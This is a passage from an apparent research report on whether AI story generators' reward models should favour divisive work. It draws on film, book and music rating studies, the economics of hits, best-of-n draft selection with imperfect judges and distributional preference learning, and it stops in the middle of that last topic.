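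The study doesn't test whether distinctive stories divide readers more, because it compares the spread of ratings with the average rating, not with novelty. Its stories would suit such a test. Readers gave the surreal ones the highest novelty score, 5.29 out of 7, so the natural next step is to check whether those stories also had the most spread for their average rating. This test would need far more than ten readers per story.

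### Readers who want different things

If disagreement about fiction is partly a matter of taste, individual readers' choices should follow patterns. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such patterns in five existing datasets, with 101 readers and 1,471 human- and machine-written stories. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the mood varies. They rescaled each reader's scores to run from 0 to 1, which removes most differences in how generously readers score and how much of the scale they use.

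For each reader, they then trained a small model to predict which of two stories that reader would score higher, and recorded which features the model relied on. The readers fell into two groups. One was mostly lay readers, whose choices depended more on readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on variety of themes, rhythm and changes of mood. The grouping method didn't use any information about who was an expert.

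This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the lay readers and the experts mostly read different stories. In one dataset, 68 business students compared film synopses by a small language model with synopses by average human writers, and favoured the model's 58% of the time. In another, seven experts compared chatbots' stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, and favoured the chatbots' 2% of the time. The two groups might partly reflect differences in the reading material and the scoring forms. Ten literature students provide better evidence, because they all judged stories written from a single prompt and some of them fell into each group. But the sample is small, and the method was set to produce exactly two groups.

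If the groups are real, readers may see much the same things in a story but care about them differently. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that readers see the same things. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, they identified qualities of text that language models struggled to convey to one another, such as comic voice, and found that people had moderate to high agreement on 76% of them. Two readers could agree that a story has a strong comic voice while only one enjoys it. Their disagreement about the story would then be stable rather than noise.

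It might also help explain why readers trained in graduate writing programmes agreed with each other much more than general readers did, since people who learned to value the same features should agree more often.

### When the audience causes the spread

Stable disagreement can arise without anything distinctive in the work. Stroube and Waguespack studied 383 million IMDb ratings of 4,012 films released in American cinemas from 1992 to 2018. Ratings were more spread out for films with a female lead than for films with a male lead. After controlling for average rating, genre, violence, studio and other features, the difference in standard deviation was 0.047. That is small compared with the typical standard deviation of 1.85, and about the same as the difference between films from independent and major studios.

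The extra disagreement came mainly from men. A female lead raised the standard deviation of men's ratings by 0.032. The increase for women was 0.009, too small to distinguish from zero. A female lead also lowered men's average rating by 0.27 and women's by 0.06.

Stroube and Waguespack suggest that some men mark these films down because of the lead's gender and others don't. If so, the disagreement would count as taste in the decomposition above, since it is stable and specific to the film, and it would remain even after a perfect correction for noise. But casting a woman as the detective doesn't make a thriller more original, so a developer who rewarded spread would partly be rewarding the audience's attitudes.

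The spread includes enthusiasm as well as hostility. Among films that averaged between 5 and 7.5, those with female leads had more ratings of 8 to 10 as well as more ratings of 1 to 3. At independent studios, they also earned about 13% more than comparable films with male leads. At major studios, they earned about 6% less, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

Films with female leads may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so they also ran an experiment. They used ChatGPT to write a film pitch for each of 20 genres, then randomly varied the lead's gender and the production team's experience. Each of 804 people read four pitches, predicted how they would rate the films and said how likely they were to watch them.

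Overall, people disagreed more about the films with male leads. Those who said they would probably watch the film disagreed more about the ones with female leads, as on IMDb. Men again accounted for the extra disagreement, especially when the team was inexperienced. Both analyses used the same pitches, so whether a female lead appeared to divide people depended on whose ratings were counted. The stories that divide a random panel paid by a developer could therefore differ from those that divide readers on a website, who choose what to read.

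## Do divisive films and books become cult works or win later acclaim?

The evidence that divided opinion at release predicts lasting value is much weaker than famous examples suggest, mainly because researchers have seldom compared how much early opinions of a work varied with how the work fared later. Some of the most admired art was ridiculed at first. Amendola and colleagues point out that "impressionism", "fauvism" and "cubism" began as insults, although the paintings now hang in great museums. If divided opinion did reliably predict lasting value, a developer would have a good reason to keep a generator's divisive stories even when they score badly.

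A divisive film or book can later gain cult status, meaning that a small, devoted audience keeps returning to it for years, or it can be reappraised, meaning that critics or institutions raise their judgment of it. Either can happen without the other, though some films achieve both. *The Night of the Hunter* (1955) was a cult film for years before critics came to regard it as an important classic.

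### A cult, a reappraisal and a fade

*Plan 9 from Outer Space*, Ed Wood's cheap 1959 science fiction film about aliens who raise the dead, is a clear example of a cult film. Stat Significant's *Which Movies Are the Most Polarizing?* recounts its history. In 1978 the film was so obscure that Michael and Harry Medved left it out of their book on the fifty worst films ever made. After readers protested, the Medveds tracked down a rare print and named it the worst film of all time in their next book. It then became a staple of midnight screenings. Some viewers now celebrate its ineptitude (a cardboard gravestone falls over on camera), while others just think it's bad.

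*Plan 9* ranks first on Stat Significant's list of polarizing films, which orders films by the standard deviation of their online ratings. But that spread can't have predicted the cult following, since many of the high ratings presumably come from people who discovered the film because of it.

Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) is a better example of a film that divided critics at first and was later reappraised. Its early detractors found it tedious, overwrought and incomprehensible. The Library of Congress added it to the National Film Registry in 1991, and directors polled by the film magazine *Sight and Sound* in 2022 ranked it first.

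Films that divided people and then disappeared are harder to document because few people write about them. In Stat Significant's *Which Movies Stand the Test of Time, and Which Don't?*, the author planned to cover long-forgotten Best Picture nominees from the 1970s onward but found he knew very little about them.

*Hannah Montana: The Movie* (2009) is a plausible example of a divisive film that lost popularity. Children who loved the television series gave it an audience, but its reviews were mixed. Stat Significant lists it among former hits that have faded, based on how often users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, rate it compared with other films of the same age. The analysis counts ratings but doesn't measure their spread, so it doesn't confirm that the film's first audience was divided.

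### What divides viewers now

Horror divides viewers more than any other genre in Stat Significant's MovieLens analysis. Family films also have widely spread ratings, perhaps because they have to please both children and parents. User tags linked to widely spread ratings include "low budget", "franchise", "musical", "Jesus" and "bad science". The most polarizing films include cult favourites such as *Pink Flamingos* and *The Rocky Horror Picture Show*, but also *Twilight* and *Transformers*.

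The genre results call for some caution because the article doesn't say whether it averaged the spread of each film's ratings or pooled all the ratings in a genre. Pooling would make a genre look divisive if it contained both excellent and terrible films, even if viewers agreed about each film.

Family films don't fit well with the idea that divisive work lasts. They are among the more divisive genres, yet children's films make up much of Stat Significant's list of faded hits. That could be because children outgrow them. Not all family films fade, though, and *The Lion King* and *Finding Nemo* remain popular.

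Another problem with using spread to find important work is that it can pick out films people enjoy because they are bad. *What is the Most Divisive Film?* ranks popular films with more than 7,000 ratings on Letterboxd, a social network for film fans, by the variance of their ratings. Most of the top ten are films of this kind, including three by the director Neil Breen. The top film is *Love on a Leash*, about a woman who falls in love with a man who is a dog during the day. On a scale from 0 to 9, its ratings have a variance of 16.2, out of a possible 20.25.

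The author wanted films that some people sincerely love, so he looked only at those made before 2000. Bad films still dominated, but the list now included *Wavelength* (1967), an experimental film in which very little happens; *Triumph of the Will*, a Nazi propaganda film; and *Salò*, a gruesome film banned in Britain for 25 years. Only *Wavelength* clearly divides people over its form, since much of the hostility to the other two may be moral.

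Being terrible can help a film survive. In *Great flicks*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton notes that people still watch some awful films, while better but mediocre ones have vanished. He says researchers don't yet know why a few bad films become enjoyable as camp. A developer who trained a generator to write more stories like *Plan 9 from Outer Space* would therefore probably get many bad stories and very few cult works.

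### What identifies lasting films

Film critics mostly agree with each other, and their judgments are fairly stable over time. Simonton has also tried to predict the exceptions from budgets, box office, awards and features such as running time and whether a film is a sequel, but these explained only 10% to 15% of the variance. Disagreement among critics and later changes in a film's standing had different predictors, which is mild evidence that they have different causes. But disagreement was studied only as an outcome, so the work doesn't test whether films that split critics were more likely to rise in standing later.

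Selection for the National Film Registry is a more concrete outcome. The Library of Congress uses the registry to preserve American films of cultural, historical or aesthetic significance, and a film must be at least ten years old to qualify. In *Cross-evaluation of metrics to estimate the significance of creative works*, Wasserman, Zeng and Amaral tested which measures best identify films in the registry.

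Besides ratings, they used a network of 42,794 citations between 15,425 American films. One film cites another if it borrows or imitates a scene, a character or some other element. They counted each film's citations and calculated its PageRank, a score that gives more weight to citations from well-cited films. They also counted "long-gap" citations, which come from films released at least 25 years later.

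| Measure | Chance that a registry film outranks another film | Average gap in predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metacritic score (combined reviews) | 93% | 6 points |
| IMDb average rating | 88% | 12 points |
| Long-gap citations | 88% | 26 points |
| Roger Ebert's star rating | 87% | 4 points |
| All citations | 86% | 19 points |
| PageRank | 85% | 19 points |
| Number of IMDb votes | 76% | 4 points |

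The middle column compares a random registry film with a random film outside the registry. The last column shows how much higher a model's predicted probability of selection is, on average, for registry films than for other films. Long-gap citations do best on that measure, but they could only be tested on films released by 1986, while the other models cover films up to 2003.

Metacritic's 93% is less impressive than it looks because the films tested had already been partly selected. Fewer than 15% of films from before 1995 have a Metacritic score, and those that do are more likely to be classics that came back to cinemas.

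None of the seven measures captures the spread of ratings, so the study can't show whether early disagreement would have improved the predictions.

Long-gap citations also take at least 25 years to appear, and some may come after a film joins the registry, so they measure lasting influence better than they predict it. *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory* is an exception. It disappointed at the box office in 1971 and gained a following about a decade later through home video and cable television. It had no citations from the first four years after release but 52 long-gap ones. Wasserman and colleagues noted that it wasn't on the registry but might join later. The Library of Congress added it in December 2014, the month the journal approved the paper.

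*Willy Wonka* also shows that a cult following can depend heavily on availability. The Soviet war film *Come and See* (1985) won critical acclaim at release and then went largely unseen for thirty years. According to Stat Significant, its revival followed a streaming release in 2016, a restoration in 2019 and a Blu-ray in 2020. It now ranks second on Letterboxd's list of the best films. There is no evidence in this history that its first audience was divided.

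### Does disagreement fade?

Amendola and colleagues come closest to following controversial films over time. They collected IMDb ratings in January 2013 and again in January 2015 for 6,030 films released between 1950 and 2012. They tracked $H$, their scaled standard deviation, on which a film above 0.64 counts as polarized. On average, the change in $H$ followed

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\frac{H-0.21}{45},$$

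where $t$ is in years. Each film's $H$ drifts towards 0.21, and the remaining distance shrinks by about 2% a year. By this formula, a film that starts at 0.80 would drop below the polarized threshold after about 14 years. After 45 years it would be at 0.43, about the same as an ordinary film.

Amendola and colleagues call this "convergence to mainstream", but a narrower spread of ratings could mean people agree that a film is good or that it is mediocre. In the same data, average ratings drifted very slowly towards 4.7 out of 10, so a film averaging 5.5 would fall slightly if it followed this trend. That trend covers films in general, and the study doesn't report whether divisive films did better. It also doesn't measure later acclaim, such as critics' polls or registry selection.

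The 45-year figure is extrapolated from two snapshots taken two years apart, each containing every vote up to that date. The total spread could narrow because the film no longer shocks anyone, so new viewers disagree less. It could also narrow without anyone becoming more tolerant, if people who would have hated the film stopped watching it. Amendola and colleagues say dated votes would allow a better analysis.

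Amendola and colleagues also found that older films have less spread than recent ones with similar averages. This could mean that filmmakers now make more divisive films or that disagreement fades with time, and they favoured the second explanation based on the two snapshots. In MovieLens, spread instead rises for films from the late 1970s onward and then falls for films from the early 2000s. The results may not conflict, because the two sites have different users and Amendola and colleagues compared only films with middling averages. But the difference is a reason to be cautious about both trends.

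### Canonical books and their readers

Research on books gives some support to the idea that divisive works win later acclaim. Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp (2025) compared the spread of novels' ratings on Goodreads, a social network for readers, with features of the text such as sentence complexity. More demanding books, whose prose resembles that of the literary canon, drew more polarized responses than mainstream books did. Aarhus University's *The book only gets 3 stars, but is considered great literature* gives James Joyce's *Ulysses* and Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* as examples of acclaimed books whose average ratings are middling because readers react to them in strong and opposite ways.

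Average ratings certainly do a poor job of picking out canonical books. Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Literary Quality*, compared 14 indicators of success for about 9,000 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. These are some of the average Goodreads ratings, out of 5:

| Group of novels | Average rating |
|---|---|
| All novels in the collection | 3.75 |
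| By authors in the Norton anthologies | 3.74 |
| By authors often assigned on English courses | 3.78 |
| Listed for the National Book Award | 3.83 |
| Listed for the Pulitzer Prize | 3.91 |
| Bestsellers | 3.94 |
| By winners of romance awards | 4.09 |

The Norton anthologies are standard university textbooks, yet Goodreads users rate novels by anthologised writers no higher than other novels. But the books these users vote onto lists of "classics" do overlap with the anthologies and course lists. Feldkamp and colleagues suggest that readers may judge enjoyment and literary quality separately. The study doesn't measure the spread of ratings, so it doesn't show whether opinion is more divided on canonical novels.

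Even where researchers measure the spread of ratings, the timing of the data is a problem. *A Matter of Perspective* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset behind this research and dates its Goodreads ratings to December 2022. *Ulysses* came out in 1922, and courses and "greatest novel" lists have since put it in front of many readers who would never have chosen it themselves, some of whom hate it. Canonical status could therefore cause the disagreement rather than result from it.

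Research on literary prizes supports this possibility. Amanda Sharkey and Balázs Kovács studied thousands of reader reviews of 32 pairs of books, each made up of a major prize winner and a book that had only been nominated. Winning led to a sharp drop in ratings. Chicago Booth reports that the effect vanished once the researchers accounted for the books' increased popularity and changes in readers' tastes. The prize had attracted readers who were less likely to enjoy the winner.

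### Why lists of vindicated works prove little

A list of masterpieces that early audiences hated can't show how often divisive works win later acclaim, because it selects on the outcome. It starts with works that people now admire and looks back for bad reviews, so it leaves out the divisive works that nobody remembers. Amendola and colleagues, describing how avant-garde movements become mainstream, mention in passing that some disappear without leaving significant traces. A fair comparison would have to count the forgotten works too.

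Here is an example with assumed numbers. Suppose studios release 10,000 films, of which 400 divide their first audiences, and suppose 400 of the 10,000 later win acclaim. The number of vindicated films then depends on whether early division has anything to do with acclaim:

| Assumption | Divisive films that win acclaim | Other films that win acclaim |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 16 of 400 (4%) | 384 of 9,600 (4%) |
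| Divisive films are three times as likely to win acclaim | 44 of 400 (11%) | 356 of 9,600 (3.7%) |

If divisiveness and later acclaim were unrelated, a journalist could still list 16 films that once divided audiences and later won critical acclaim. If the link were strong, the list could include 44, but 89% of divisive films would still fail to win acclaim, and 89% of acclaimed films would never have been divisive. To tell which situation is real, readers would also need the number of divisive films that failed and the share of other films that won acclaim.

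A threefold increase would still be worth having. A publisher who could cheaply try many divisive works might accept eight failures for each success, but a developer who releases a single tuned model to everyone can tolerate fewer.

### A fair test

A better study would start with every film released in a chosen period, including those nobody watches any more, and measure the spread of ratings from the first few weeks, before later fans arrive. Researchers could use old films if the ratings have dates. Stat Significant's *Which Movies Have "Aged Poorly"?* compared average MovieLens ratings from 1995–2004 with those from 2018–2023, so researchers could look up early ratings for at least some films from the late 1990s and see how those films fared later.

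The researchers would need to define the outcome before they looked at the results, and they should test cult status and reappraisal separately. For cult status, they could count how often people still rate or watch a film after 15 years compared with others of the same age, and check whether a small group of devoted viewers accounts for much of the activity. For reappraisal, they could use registry selection or critics' polls. Awards given soon after release are a weaker measure. Stat Significant found that MovieLens users rate about 51% of Best Picture nominees less often than expected. Public Books' *Who Cares about Literary Prizes?* finds that shortlisted novels are far more likely than others to attract readers and scholars later, but some winners attract almost none.

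A simple model for either outcome would be

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + f(m) + g(n) + \text{controls}.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the film achieves the outcome, $s$ is the spread of its early ratings, $m$ is their average and $n$ is their number. The functions $f$ and $g$ allow the effects of $m$ and $n$ to be nonlinear. The idea that divisive films last predicts a positive $\beta_1$, meaning that among films with the same average and number of early ratings, the more divisive ones are more likely to achieve the outcome.

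Controlling for $m$ matters because ratings have less room to spread when $m$ is near either end of the scale. The other controls should include genre, studio, how widely the film was available afterwards and the lead's gender, since Stroube and Waguespack found more disagreement about films with female leads.

The study should also adjust for who does the rating. *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025) analysed 566,121 Goodreads ratings and found that differences between readers explained about 30% of the variance, while differences between books explained 3.5%. If films are similar, a film could look divisive just because its first audience mixed generous and harsh raters. Researchers could correct for this by using dated ratings that the same people gave other films. Differences between books explained more of the variance among experienced reviewers (7.7%),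 so researchers should probably measure early disagreement separately for critics and casual viewers.

First-week ratings may make some divisive films look universally loved, because fans may be the first to rate them. Amendola and colleagues cite research that found this pattern in books, where early reviews came from fans and later ones from more casual readers. Preview screenings with a randomly chosen audience would avoid this bias, but studios rarely publish the results.

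The sample also has to be large. Under the numbers assumed above, in a study of only 50 divisive films, two would win acclaim on average if there were no link, and five or six if the threefold link were real. Chance alone would produce at least five about 5% of the time. If the researchers required that many before claiming a link, they would miss the real one about a third of the time.

Finally, the researchers should run the model again, replacing $s$ with the share of very high ratings and the share of very low ones. A cult film needs devoted fans, but it may not need anyone to hate it. If the high ratings predict a lasting audience and the low ratings don't improve the prediction, a developer would do better to look for enthusiasm than for disagreement.

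## What do the economics of hits imply for choosing an objective?

Film studios and record labels routinely back projects that will probably lose money, because one large success can pay for many failures. A developer who tunes a generator for average liking has much less reason to gamble. Whether developers should copy the studios depends on why studios gamble and on who bears the loss when a gamble fails.

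Risk and divisiveness are different. A film is risky if the studio can't tell how well it will do, and polarizing if it splits the people who see it. A studio may not know whether a new comedy will work, even if everyone who sees it will agree about it. So evidence that taking risks pays doesn't by itself show that dividing an audience pays.

### Why studios don't only make sequels

De Vany and Walls (1999), in *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, analysed the North American takings of 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. In 1982–84 dollars, the median film took $6.9 million, but the average was $17 million because a few hits pulled it up. The studio's share is roughly half the takings. After subtracting its budget, the median film lost about $3.8 million, and only about the top 22% broke even in cinemas. (These figures leave out advertising costs, and also income from video, television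 and foreign sales.)

Among films that took at least $40 million, the takings $X$ closely followed a Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{40}{x}\right)^{1.91}.$$

By this formula, 27% of the films that reach $40 million go on to pass $80 million, and 27% of those go on to pass $160 million. Under a bell curve, the chance of doubling again would shrink rapidly. An exponent below 2 also means that the distribution has infinite variance, so the measured variance does not converge as more films come out. The finding of infinite variance is fragile, because 1.91 is close to 2 and the exponent for films without stars was 2.26. The finding that a few films earn much of the money is far more secure. In *General stable models of the rate of return to Hollywood films*, Walls also rejected the bell curve in favour of a lopsided distribution.

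Sequels are the obvious safe choice. This is how their takings, as a multiple of budget, compare with those of dramas:

| Films | Median | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequels | 1.59 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Dramas | 0.47 | 1.81 | 17.19 |
| All films | 0.72 | 1.86 | 11.81 |

A film needs a multiple of about 2 to break even. The median sequel does more than three times as well as the median drama, but sequels and dramas have almost the same average. A studio that judged projects by their median result would make only sequels, and it would gain little on average.

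The averages depend heavily on a few films with tiny budgets. *The Brothers McMullen* took 417 times its budget and *El Mariachi* took 292 times. Without those two, the average for all films would fall from 1.86 to about 1.51. *The Brothers McMullen* made only $3 million in profit, so a huge multiple doesn't necessarily mean a large profit.

De Vany and Walls conclude that studios should want films with "a large upside variance" and might do better to choose whole portfolios than to approve films one at a time. The variance has to be on the upside because a wider range of flops doesn't help anyone.

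Studios have to gamble because they can't tell hits from flops beforehand. The economist Richard Caves calls this the "nobody knows" property, after the screenwriter William Goldman's remark that "nobody knows anything". In *Creative industries*, Caves says that consumer approval stays highly uncertain until the producer has spent all the money. De Vany and Walls could explain only 12% of the variation in films' profits using genre, age rating, year, and whether a film had stars or was a sequel.

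### Eight histories of the same songs

Part of this unpredictability comes from audiences influencing each other. This effect is hard to measure because each film or song normally comes out only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same market several times.

Their website, MusicLab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Visitors chose songs to hear, rated them from one star to five, and could then download them. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others went to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads and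 built up its own download counts for the same 48 songs.

The team ran this experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded, which made their popularity much more obvious.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger when the site ranked the songs.

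Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Even knowing each person's tastes perfectly wouldn't have been enough to predict the hits. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants, in which the site showed people false download counts that reversed the songs' real popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

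Lucky early leads are a problem for any reward model that learns from popularity. Fein and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit upvotes, and forum readers can often see which stories are already doing well. Some of what their model learned as quality may therefore be the result of such a lead.

MusicLab doesn't show that divisive songs do better or worse than others. Its main measure was downloads, which, like upvotes, don't record how much someone liked a song.

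### Releasing more when nobody knows

If nobody can pick the hits in advance, releasing more works is more valuable. The number of new music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 as digital technology made them cheaper to produce and sell. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) estimated what American listeners gained from the increase. They inferred each song's appeal from its digital sales, then calculated what listeners would have lost in 2011 if two thirds of that year's new songs had never come out.

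The loss depends on which songs are missing. If record labels could predict a song's appeal perfectly, they would have dropped the least popular ones, and listeners would have lost only $0.51 million. If labels could forecast appeal only roughly, from information such as the artist's past sales and age, they would have dropped some surprise hits as well, and listeners would have lost $10.09 million, about 20 times as much.

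That ratio is sensitive to how well labels can forecast. The forecast Aguiar and Waldfogel used explained 32% of the variation in songs' appeal. If labels could explain 43%, the ratio would drop to 7.6. Both losses are small next to the $7 billion of recorded music sold that year, partly because listeners would still have had more than two million older songs.

The gain here comes from releasing more songs rather than choosing riskier ones, and it requires listeners to find the good songs among the extra releases. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* makes the same point and suggests that internet radio and online reviewers have helped listeners find those songs.

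### The best of several drafts

A developer can generate many drafts at little cost, so the quality of the best one matters. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that most organisations looking for new ideas would prefer one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones to 100 merely good ones. The quality of the chosen idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and how well the organisation can tell which is best.

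Suppose a generator can write in two styles. Safe drafts have an average quality of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, while risky drafts have an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best of $n$ drafts is

$$\mu + \sigma e_n,$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

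| Number of drafts | Best safe draft | Best risky draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 5.56 | 5.63 |
| 5 | 6.16 | 6.83 |
| 20 | 6.87 | 8.24 |

The safe style is better with one draft, but the risky style is slightly better with two. If risky drafts averaged 4 instead of 4.5, the developer would need four drafts for the risky style to be better.

The table assumes that someone can always identify the best draft. Girotra and colleagues found that people are bad at this. They had 44 students, in groups of four, invent products for a sports shop or a student room. Each group worked together for 30 minutes in one condition, and in the other its members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Large panels of business students and potential customers rated the 443 resulting ideas. When the groups ranked their own best ideas, the correlation between their rankings and the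 panels' ratings was below 0.2.

If the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality is $\rho$, the expected quality of the draft the judge picks is $\mu + \rho\sigma e_n$. With $\rho = 0.2$ and 20 drafts, this gives 5.37 for the safe style and 5.25 for the risky one. The risky style catches up at about 100 drafts.

This calculation uses the same correlation for both styles, which may undervalue risky drafts. If the judge's errors are the same size in points for both styles, the wider spread in quality among risky drafts raises their correlation to 0.38. The judge's top pick from 20 risky drafts would then be worth 5.91, well above the safe pick. But a reward model trained mostly on conventional stories might make larger errors on strange ones.

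Earlier results give some idea of how good reward models are at this. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a judge that picks the better of two random stories with accuracy $a$ has a correlation of

$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

The 78% accuracy of Fein and colleagues' model on its own test corresponds to about 0.77. With a judge that good, the risky style wins from three drafts onward. The standard reward models in WritingPreferenceBench averaged 52.7%, which corresponds to only 0.08, and at that level no practical number of drafts would make the risky style worthwhile if the correlation were the same for both styles. Neither test used random pairs, so these are rough conversions. But they suggest that a developer should find out how well the judge works before encouraging the generator to take risks. (Training methods that reward the best of several samples, covered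 later, depend on the judge in the same way.)

In the experiment by Girotra and colleagues, groups whose members began by working alone produced better top ideas, mainly because they had about three times as many ideas and the ideas were better on average. The variance in quality was about the same in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't itself show that variety improves the best ideas.

### Letting one champion decide

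Some investors deal with uncertainty by changing how they vote. *Catching Outliers* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that major venture capital firms let a single partner approve an early-stage investment but use a more conventional majority vote for later-stage ones. The firms say the single-partner rule is meant to avoid missing exceptional companies.

The rule makes a big difference to divisive work. Suppose five random readers decide whether to publish a story, and each votes for it only if they love it:

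| Readers who love the story | Chance that a majority approves | Chance that at least one approves |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 23% |

If one champion is enough for a story to be approved, most stories like P will get through. But so will nearly a quarter of the stories that only one reader in twenty loves, and there may be far more of those than stories like P.

A venture capital firm can afford many mistakes because it can lose only what it invested, while a success may return many times that amount. Its partners still have a reason to be selective, because they lose their colleagues' respect if they keep backing bad companies, but an anonymous rater risks nothing by giving a story top marks. An upper-quantile reward, which depends on a work's most enthusiastic readers, is a less extreme version of the champion rule because it requires more than one fan.

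### Which audiences get served

A producer that could predict everyone's taste perfectly might still ignore a minority. In 1952, the economist Peter Steiner modelled radio stations that earn money for each listener. Baker and George credit him and Jack Beebe with showing how competing broadcasters might duplicate mass programming and offer too little for niche audiences.

For example, suppose 780 listeners want pop music, 220 want drama, and nobody will listen to anything else. Stations that broadcast the same thing share its audience equally. Two competing stations both play pop, because half the pop audience (390) is bigger than the whole drama audience. A third station also plays pop, because it would still get 260 listeners. Only a fourth station would do better with drama, because it would get 195 listeners by playing pop.

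If one company owned two stations, a second pop station would only take listeners from its first, while a drama station would add 220 new ones. In this model, the minority gets a drama station from a monopolist with two channels but not from three competitors.

Beebe (1977), in *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets*, gave counterexamples. The crucial assumption is that people listen only to their first choice. If instead everyone will put up with a variety show when nothing better is on, the monopolist can broadcast only that show, even though it is nobody's favourite, keep all 1,000 listeners and save the cost of a second channel. A competitor could then take 780 of them by playing pop.

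A company whose general-purpose chatbot writes stories for everyone is in a similar position. Like Steiner's monopolist with two channels, it could give P to P's fans and S to other readers. But if P's fans will accept S without complaint, the company has little commercial reason to do the extra work. The radio station also resembles a pooled Bradley-Terry model in that it earns no more from a devoted listener than from one who barely prefers it to silence.

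Competition from specialist generators, such as the image model that Krea built around a particular taste, could help. But *Is Having More Channels Really Better?* shows, in a model of television where broadcasters choose both the type and the quality of their programmes, that more competition can lead to lower-quality programmes.

### Do people buy divisive products?

Buyers sometimes find a wide spread of ratings useful. Someone choosing between two books with the same middling average has a good reason to pick the more divisive one if they recognise their own taste in its five-star reviews.

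Monic Sun (2012) built a model around this idea in *How Does the Variance of Product Ratings Matter?* and tested it on books sold by Amazon and Barnes & Noble. Ratings that varied more were associated with better relative sales on Amazon, but only when a book's average was below 4.1 stars, as it was for 35% of the books. When the average is high, buyers already expect to like the book, so they mainly take disagreement as a sign that they might not.

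Clemons, Gao and Hitt (2006) found a similar pattern for craft beer in *When Online Reviews Meet Hyperdifferentiation*. Sales of new beers grew faster when their ratings varied more, and also when the top quarter of their ratings was especially high. The second result is evidence that growth is linked to enthusiasm as well as disagreement, because a beer can have very high top ratings without many low ones.

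Some buyers may even like a product more because people disagree about it. In *Self-Expression Cues in Product Rating Distributions*, Rozenkrants, Wheeler and Shiv (2017) found that people see polarizing products as a better way to express who they are, and prefer them more when they want to express themselves. A T-shirt that everyone likes reveals little about its wearer. This motive probably matters less for a story read alone.

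These findings concern buyers who can see the ratings and decide for themselves. A developer who uses spread as a training reward would choose the divisive work for the reader, without showing the reader the ratings that made it attractive to those buyers.

### Where the comparison with a studio fails

A studio keeps the profits from a hit, and its loss on a flop can't exceed what it spent. Filmgoers can read reviews, avoid films they expect to hate and walk out of ones they misjudged. But someone who asks a chatbot for a story often sees a single result and has no reviews to consult. In the example with safe and risky drafts, this case is the first row of the table, where the safe style is better by half a point.

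That is a reason to choose the safer option only if the more distinctive one is worse on average, which isn't true of P. P's average utility is 1.2 and S's is 0, so P is still the better single output for a developer who wants to maximise average utility. But with a single output, readers who dislike P can't switch to something else. If they could stop after a page and read S instead, they would each lose only 0.5 instead of 2, and average utility would rise from 1.2 to 2.1.

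However, the developer's income may not follow readers' utility. A subscriber who adores P pays the same monthly fee as one who finds S acceptable, but a subscriber who hates P may cancel. If delighted readers don't bring in new subscribers, the developer makes more money from S even though readers would get more from P.

Most chatbot stories also can't become hits the way films do, because they are written for one person and usually go no further. A film can start small and reach millions because people recommend it or notice that it is popular. The value of private stories is therefore probably much less unequal than film revenues, which weakens the case for accepting many failures in pursuit of one huge success. That case may be stronger for writers who publish what they generate.

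Developers have a big advantage over studios because they can generate 20 stories for very little money and let the user look at several openings, whereas a studio must pay for a film before it finds out whether people like it. A novelist who asks for 20 premises can discard 19 of them in a minute, so the value of the set depends almost entirely on the best one. This doesn't hold for a parent who asks for a bedtime story and starts reading it aloud, because the parent doesn't compare drafts first.

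Chatbot users often aren't in the novelist's position either. A person who reads one generated story every night experiences all of them, not just the best. With the drafts above, their stories would average 5 in the safe style and 4.5 in the risky one, however many nights they read. The risky style would be better for them only if they could abandon bad stories early or return to the best ones.

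## How can a reward model learn the spread of opinion?

A developer who wants to give Story P credit for its fans first has to know roughly how many it has and how much they like it. A single score doesn't contain that information. A distributional reward model is meant to provide it by outputting a distribution of scores for each work. The main difficulty is the training data, because a typical preference dataset consists of anonymous choices between two works, and such choices carry little information about how readers differ.

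### Fitting a distribution to choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda result, also proposed a method called distributional preference learning. In its mean-and-variance version, a neural network outputs two numbers for each work $a$, a mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(a)$. Together they describe a bell curve of readers' utilities. To predict a comparison, the model imagines one independent draw from each work's curve, and the higher draw wins. If the rater chose $a$ over $b$, the loss is

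$$-\log \Phi(d/s).$$

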